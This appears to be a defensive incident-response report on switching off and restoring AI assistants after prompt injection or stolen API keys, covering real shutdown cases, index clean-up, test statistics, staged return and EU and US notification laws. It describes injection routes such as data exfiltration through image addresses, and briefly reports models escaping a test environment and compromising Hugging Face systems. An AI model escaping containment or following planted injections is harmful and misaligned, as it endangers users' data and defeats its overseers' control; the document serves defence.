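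ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode can fail like any other control. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports that researchers found a way around it. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September 2026, according to Capstone Technologies Group's *ChatGPT Lockdown Mode Bypass Exfiltrates Chats Without User Interaction*.

### How the shutdowns compare

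| Company | What it turned off | Time before the cut | Time off | What customers had to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft | Salesforce tokens, then all of Drift | 12 days of data theft before the tokens stopped working | 11 days for Drift | Replace secrets in the stolen data, revoke API keys and reconnect |
| GitHub | Images in Copilot Chat | 6 to 11 weeks after a researcher found the flaw | GitHub made it the lasting fix | Nothing that GitHub announced |
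| Asana | The connector for AI tools | 34 days with the bug | 13 days | Delete other companies' data and reconnect |
| OpenRouter | Three providers | Months of prompt theft | Not known | Replace any secrets in the stolen prompts |

GitHub switched off the least, and its change was the easiest to keep because Copilot Chat is nearly as useful without images. Salesloft and Asana had to restore what they turned off because their customers depended on it, and each needed more than a week. An owner choosing between two switches that would both stop an attack should therefore consider how long customers could manage without what each one turns off.

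GitHub could limit what it switched off partly because Legit Security had shown exactly how the data left, and there was no known theft. Salesloft had much less information. It assumed that the problem was limited to Salesforce, and had to widen its response when Google found that email tokens were also compromised. This supports starting with a broad response when the attacker's reach is uncertain. In the Drift case, that would have meant revoking all the product's tokens on 20 August, but not necessarily taking the chatbot off every website.

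Salesloft and OpenRouter revoked access too late for the customers whose data had already been taken. Asana may also have acted too late, although nobody has shown that a customer misused another's data. Salesloft and Asana both acted on the day they noticed the problem, so nearly all the delay came before detection, as it did in the theft from METR. Salesloft could have watched for unusual connections, and Asana could have tested whether one customer could read another's data.

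The Drift incident left customers with by far the most work, because they had to replace credentials that Salesloft had not issued and could not revoke. Amazon's response to the prompt planted in its Q coding assistant was also incomplete until users acted, but they only had to install a new version.

None of these companies publicly described turning off a single tool, one document source or an assistant's memory during an attack. The published guidance includes these narrower switches, and they make sense in theory, but the four cases provide no evidence of how well they work in a real incident.

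### Why so few cases are public

Companies publish few detailed accounts of turning off an AI feature, and those few are not typical. Salesloft and Asana had many business customers who would notice an outage and needed to check their own data. A shop that turned off its assistant for an hour after a strange refund would have little reason to write about it. The published accounts therefore probably omit short, well-handled incidents, as well as those the owner never noticed.

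Injection cases have a further bias, because researchers publish their demonstrations to get flaws fixed and build their reputations, while criminals don't publish their attacks. A company that receives a researcher's report also knows the attack route before it acts and may have weeks to respond, so a narrow repair such as GitHub's is more likely. Someone facing a live attack on the shop would have neither advantage.

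Incident databases can count demonstrations as incidents. OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025) classifies the Copilot Chat flaw as an "AI Incident", although its explanation refers to potential harm and the known leak was a demonstration. Estimates of how often attackers succeed will be too high if they include such entries.

A list of shutdowns also leaves out features that companies left on. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reports that Grok was still leaking data in August 2026, two months after xAI learned of the flaw. Companies that leave a feature on rarely explain why, so outsiders can't tell whether they judged the risk small, had no suitable switch, or thought the outage would cost too much.

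## When is it safe to switch back on, and who must be told?

The shop can keep its assistant off until it has good evidence that turning it back on is safe, but it often must tell the authorities sooner, because the shortest legal deadlines expire within hours or days.

### After a stolen credential

A stolen credential is the easier case, because most of the conditions for return have a test with a clear answer.

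The old key must no longer work. Staff keep trying it from an outside computer until the provider's known delay has passed, about half an hour for a Google key. They then send the same request with the new key. If that also fails, the request itself may be faulty, so the old key's failure doesn't show that it has been disabled. Staff also test anything the thief could have obtained with the old key, such as temporary cloud credentials, which may still work after the key is disabled.

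Staff should fix the leak before installing a new key, and the new key should allow less than the old one. If the old key could run any model from anywhere, the new one might run only the assistant's cheap model, only from the shop's servers, at no more than 60 calls a minute. Staff can test the model restriction by requesting an expensive model and confirming that the request is refused.

The thief may also have created accounts, keys or scheduled jobs. Staff need to list everything added or changed since the earliest date the thief could have had access, and remove whatever nobody can explain. Searching only the week before the alarm would have missed the guest user that Salesloft's attackers added months earlier.

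Finally, usage should be back to normal. The best check is whether the number of calls the provider bills for matches the number the application logs. A normal-looking total is weaker evidence, as the theft from METR showed. Comparing the counts takes several days, but the shop can restart the assistant under a low spending cap in the meantime.

### After a prompt injection

The shop has to remove the planted text from every place the assistant reads. Retrieval programs usually cut documents into passages and store each one in an index with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Deleting the original document may not be enough, because the index can still hold its passages. CoSAI therefore includes rebuilding the embeddings in the clean-up.

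| Where the text may be | What to do | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The document, review or order note | Save a copy for investigators, then delete it | Search the source for distinctive phrases |
| The retrieval index | Rebuild it from clean documents | Ask the questions that used to retrieve the passage, and read what comes back |
| Summaries and help pages | Rewrite everything the assistant produced from the document | Trace them by source, because a summary may use different words |
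| Memory | Delete notes from the affected sessions | Open a new session for those customers and read the full prompt |
| Backups | Mark every backup made since the text arrived | Restore one to a test copy and repeat the searches |

Backups are easy to forget. If an attacker planted the text three months ago, restoring last week's backup would put it back.

Staff then list everything the assistant did under the injection and mark each action as reversed, irreversible or still unknown. The shop can cancel a pending refund and correct an altered order note, but it can't recall an email. The email stays on the list because someone has to tell the people whose data it contained. Meghnagi and colleagues would also check which other systems trusted the model's output. For example, if the assistant marked an order as returned, the warehouse program may have changed its stock figures.

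The last condition is that the next successful injection must do less harm. If the shop's code checks who owns each order, an injection in the same ticket might succeed again, but it would not expose any information about other customers.

### What a passed test proves

Developers know why a parameterised query stops SQL injection, so a few tests are enough to confirm that they implemented it correctly. Nobody has a comparable explanation for why a model refused a malicious ticket, so the shop must rely on its test results alone.

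A calculation called the rule of three shows how much those results are worth. It takes the earlier formula for n failed attempts in a row, (1 − p)^n, and finds the success rate p at which that would happen only 5% of the time. This is the 95% upper bound:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After 300 clean runs, the attack's success rate could still be as high as 1%.

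| Clean runs | Success rate could still be | Attempts for an even chance of success at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 7 |
| 300 | 1% | 69 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 693 |

An attacker could therefore still have an even chance of success with about a quarter as many attempts as the shop ran tests. One success in 300 runs would raise the upper bound to about 1.6%.

The runs also have to be independent. If the application reuses a saved reply, or its settings make the model always pick the most likely token, 300 runs of one ticket may amount to a single test. If the shop instead tries ten attacks 30 times each and they all fail, the average success rate is probably below 1%, but any one of the ten could still work 10% of the time.

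Staff should also run the same attack on a copy without the repair to see how often it succeeds. If it succeeds only 5% of the time there, it would still fail 20 times in a row 36% of the time, even if the repair did nothing. With 60 runs, that chance falls below 5%.

Most importantly, the bound covers only the attacks the shop tried. An adaptive attacker reads the refusal, changes the wording and tries again. CoSAI recommends trying to reproduce the original attack and holding red-team exercises, in which testers act as attackers and invent new methods. It is encouraging if the red team can't get an attack through, but the rule of three doesn't apply to its attempts because each one builds on the last.

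Meghnagi and colleagues recommend that developers maintain a set of attacks and ordinary tasks, run it before every release, and release the application only if it passes. For a language model, the shop has to define "passes" in advance. It might require no successful attacks in 300 runs and no more than a small drop in the share of legitimate tickets resolved.

Limits in ordinary code are much easier to verify. A programmer can read the code that checks who owns an order, then test it with a script that requests every order in a test database. If the shop can make only one kind of repair before switching the assistant back on, it should choose limits in code.

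### Should a feature with a remaining risk return?

If the shop waited for a complete fix to prompt injection, it might never turn the assistant back on. But at least one attacker now knows the method works, so the shop shouldn't restore everything just because the risk was always there.

Suppose attackers send 20 malicious tickets a day and each has a 1% chance of success, for an average of 0.2 successes a day. A leak of other customers' records costs the shop $5,000, and letting the assistant send email and issue refunds by itself saves $500 a day in staff time.

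| What the shop changes first | Successes per day | Cost of each | Average daily loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 | $5,000 | $1,000 |
| A model ten times as resistant | 0.02 | $5,000 | $100 |
| Code that blocks other people's orders | 0.2 | $40, for one undeserved refund | $8 |

With no changes, the tools cost more than they save and should stay off. Either repair would justify switching them back on, but the code reduces the loss further, and the shop can be more confident that it works. An attacker who finds a reliable wording might send hundreds of tickets instead of 20, so the shop also needs a daily limit on refunds, such as $400, to cap how much it can lose in a day.

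The calculation leaves out harm to customers, who gain little from the $500. If a leak could endanger someone, a person should approve each message, even when the average loss looks small. Some functions may not be worth restoring, as GitHub decided about images in Copilot Chat.

### A staged return

CoSAI recommends gradual restoration, with extra monitoring and management approval at the main stages. For the shop's assistant, the stages might be these:

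| Stage | What the assistant may do | Condition for the next stage | Condition for switching off again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only, at least three days | Look up the ticket author's own orders and draft replies for staff to send | Staff can explain every lookup, and honest customers get correct answers | The database returns another customer's order |
| Low-risk tools, at least one week | Send replies to the address on the customer's account, without outside links or images | Staff find nothing unexpected in a daily sample of emails | An email goes to any other address |
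| Refunds, at least two weeks | Refund up to $40 per order and $400 a day | Refunds match genuine complaints | The day's refunds reach the limit, or one goes to an order with no complaint |
| Normal service | Everything the shop has decided to restore | None | The same conditions, which now stay in force |

Most of the conditions for switching off are events that the shop's code should make impossible. A blocked attempt to read a stranger's order should end only that conversation, but if the database returns the order, the limit on access has failed. Legitimate refunds for a bad batch of kettles, however, could reach the refund limit, so reaching it turns off only refunds until staff have looked at the cases.

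A week of live service without problems is weak evidence that the application can withstand attacks. By the rule of three, 2,000 trouble-free tickets suggest that fewer than 0.15% of ordinary tickets go wrong. But if only a handful of those tickets were malicious, there is still almost no evidence about how the application handles attacks. Staff should therefore send their own attacks through a test customer's account during each stage.

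The shop can start each stage with a small share of tickets, on a morning when the people who made the repair are at work. Restored tools should work only in new conversations, as Dongol's rule requires. CoSAI suggests reviewing the incident within one or two weeks of resolving it, and the shop can use that review to decide whether to make any limits permanent.

### Legal deadlines

None of the main notification laws depends on whether the attacker used a prompt injection or a stolen key. They depend on what the incident affected and what kind of company it happened to. These are the duties as of December 2026:

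| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, the EU's data protection law (Articles 33 and 34) | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after the company becomes aware; without undue delay for people at high risk | The data protection authority, and the people at high risk |
| NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive (Article 23) | A significant incident at a company in a listed sector, such as energy or online marketplaces | Early warning in 24 hours, a fuller notice in 72, and a final report a month after that notice | The national incident response team or another national authority |
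| DORA, the EU's rules on financial firms' computer systems (Article 19) | A major incident at a financial firm | Four hours after the firm classifies it as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware; two later reports | The firm's financial supervisor, and clients whose financial interests it affects |
| EU AI Act (Article 73), not yet in effect in practice | A serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | Up to 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The market surveillance authority where it happened, or in some cases the EU's AI Office |
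| US Securities and Exchange Commission rule (Form 8-K, Item 1.05) | A cybersecurity incident that is material to a listed company's investors | Four business days after the company decides it is material | Investors, through a public filing with the Commission |

Suppose the shop sells to customers in the EU. The duties would apply to its two incidents as follows:

| Law | Ticket that emailed three customers' records | Stolen model-provider key |
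|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Notify the authority, and tell the three customers | Nothing to notify if the key could only run models; a possible breach if it could read files about customers |
| NIS2 | Does not cover an ordinary shop; three records would rarely be significant for a marketplace | A large bill could make it significant for a marketplace |
| DORA | Applies only if a bank or other financial firm runs the assistant | The same |
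| AI Act | Not a high-risk system | Not a high-risk system |
| US rule | Unlikely to be material | Could be material if the bill is large for the company |

The GDPR deadline runs from when a company becomes aware of a breach, which European data protection authorities interpret as being reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. Once staff have read the log and seen three strangers' records in an email, the company is aware. It doesn't need to know how the injection worked before giving notice, because the law lets it send the details in stages. It must keep a record of every breach, even one that doesn't require notice.

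The shop may also have to notify when the attack was on someone else. If a model provider loses customers' details that it handles for the shop, it has to tell the shop without undue delay, and the shop then has to decide whether to notify the authority. This could apply to a customer of the providers that OpenRouter dropped, if attackers read prompts containing personal data.

EU governments want to relax some of these rules. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced their negotiating position on data protection and cyber reporting on 21 October. Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) reports that the position includes longer deadlines and a review of which breaches companies must report, but stresses that no obligation has changed yet. The governments must still negotiate the proposal with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize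 negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), so the 72-hour limit still applies.

NIS2 mostly covers medium-sized and large companies, and a shop that sells only its own kettles is outside it. A site where other merchants sell may count as an online marketplace. For marketplaces, an EU implementing regulation treats an incident as significant if it causes, or could cause, a direct loss above €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. A stolen key with no spending limit could cause a loss that large within a week at Google's worst rates. Because potential losses count, a marketplace may have to report before the bill gets that high.

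A bank with the same assistant would have much less time than the shop. Under DORA, a malicious intrusion into a critical service can count as major because of the data it puts at risk, even if it affects few customers. The bank would then have to send an update within 72 hours of its first notice and a final report within a month of the update.

For a listed company, the four days start when it decides that the incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The rule requires the company to make that decision without unreasonable delay. State laws may also apply. CoSAI notes that all 50 US states have their own breach notification laws, and recommends getting legal advice on which rules apply.

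#### When Article 73 starts

The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) consultation page gave August 2026 as the start date for Article 73, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since postponed the act's rules that classify AI systems as high-risk and set most of their makers' obligations. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the act, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

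The amendment does not list Article 73 among the postponed provisions, so read literally, the article has applied since 2 August 2026, the act's general start date. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules defining them are not yet in effect. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the two later dates for the reporting duty itself. That is the more practical reading, so companies should prepare for Article 73 but will probably have nothing to report under it in December 2026.

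The shop's assistant would probably remain outside it even then. Annex III covers areas such as employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, and answering questions about kettles doesn't fall under any of these. An assistant that decided who could borrow money might be high-risk. If it leaked applicants' records, its provider (the company that put the system on the market) would have to consider whether the leak was a serious incident.

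According to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 73* page, a provider must also tell the authorities before it investigates in any way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the cause. Turning a tool off with a flag leaves the evidence intact, but testing repairs on the live system, such as a new prompt or a rebuilt index, might not. As with the GDPR, the first report may be incomplete.

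#### Duties of software and model makers

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of digital products, including software, have also had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products and severe incidents that affect the products' security, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. They send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours to a national incident response team, through a single EU platform. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix for an exploited vulnerability, or within a month for a severe incident. If someone planted a prompt in a coding assistant today, as happened to Amazon Q in 2025, the assistant's maker would probably have to report it. The shop's website alone would not normally count as a digital product under these rules, but a phone app the shop publishes might.

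Makers of the most powerful models have separate duties under the AI Act. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident that OpenAI disclosed to the AI Office, in which the company's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face's systems. A report by a model's maker doesn't replace any notice the application's owner has to send.

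### Working out what the model disclosed

A breach notice should state whose data leaked, which can be hard to establish when the data leaked in a message written by a language model. An ordinary database leak consists of copied rows, but a model can summarise a record, translate it or mix details from several customers in one sentence. An attacker can also use an injection to make the model encode the data in an image address, so that a search for the customer's name doesn't find it.

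The model may also invent details. If a reply includes a street address, staff have to check it against the database before concluding that it belongs to a customer. Asking the model what it disclosed doesn't help, because it may produce a plausible list unrelated to what happened.

Investigators can instead work from three sets of records. Suppose the email contained details of three customers, the session's prompts contained the records of 12, and the database token could reach those of 50,000.

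| What staff can establish | Whose data to treat as disclosed |
|---|---|
| The full email and every other outgoing request are in the logs | The three customers in the email |
| The prompts survive, but some replies or image requests are missing | All 12 whose records were in the prompts |
| The token leaked, and the database has no usable log | All 50,000 |

The shop can give the authority the higher figure as a maximum and reduce it as the evidence improves. Writing to all 50,000 customers at once would be excessive if staff could confirm within hours that only three records had left the system. But waiting weeks to be certain would leave people exposed to fraud that a warning might have prevented.

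### What to tell the model provider and customers

After a key theft, the shop should give the provider the key's identifier, the times of the first and last suspicious calls, the models used and any internet addresses it has found. It should ask the provider to preserve usage records, look for other keys or sessions the thief created, and review the charges. The shop should leave the full key out of the message, even after revocation, because support tickets can leak.

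After an injection, the provider needs the malicious text, the model's version, settings and raw reply, and how often the attack worked in repeated tests. CoSAI recommends reporting such weaknesses to providers responsibly and removing personal data from incident reports. Staff should send the malicious text as a clearly labelled attachment through the provider's security contact, because an AI assistant may be sorting the ordinary support messages and could read the instructions too.

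Where the GDPR requires the company to notify affected customers, the notice must describe in plain language what happened, the likely consequences and what the company has done about it, and name a contact. The shop could write that someone tricked its automated assistant and received the customer's name, address and recent purchases by email. It should warn that a fraudster might mention the kettle order to seem genuine, and advise the customer not to follow links in such messages.

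The shop shouldn't say that no card numbers leaked unless its logs support that. Salesloft's first assurance to some Drift customers proved wrong within days. The shop also shouldn't promise that the attack can't happen again. If staff have tested the new limit, it can tell customers that the assistant can no longer open other people's orders.
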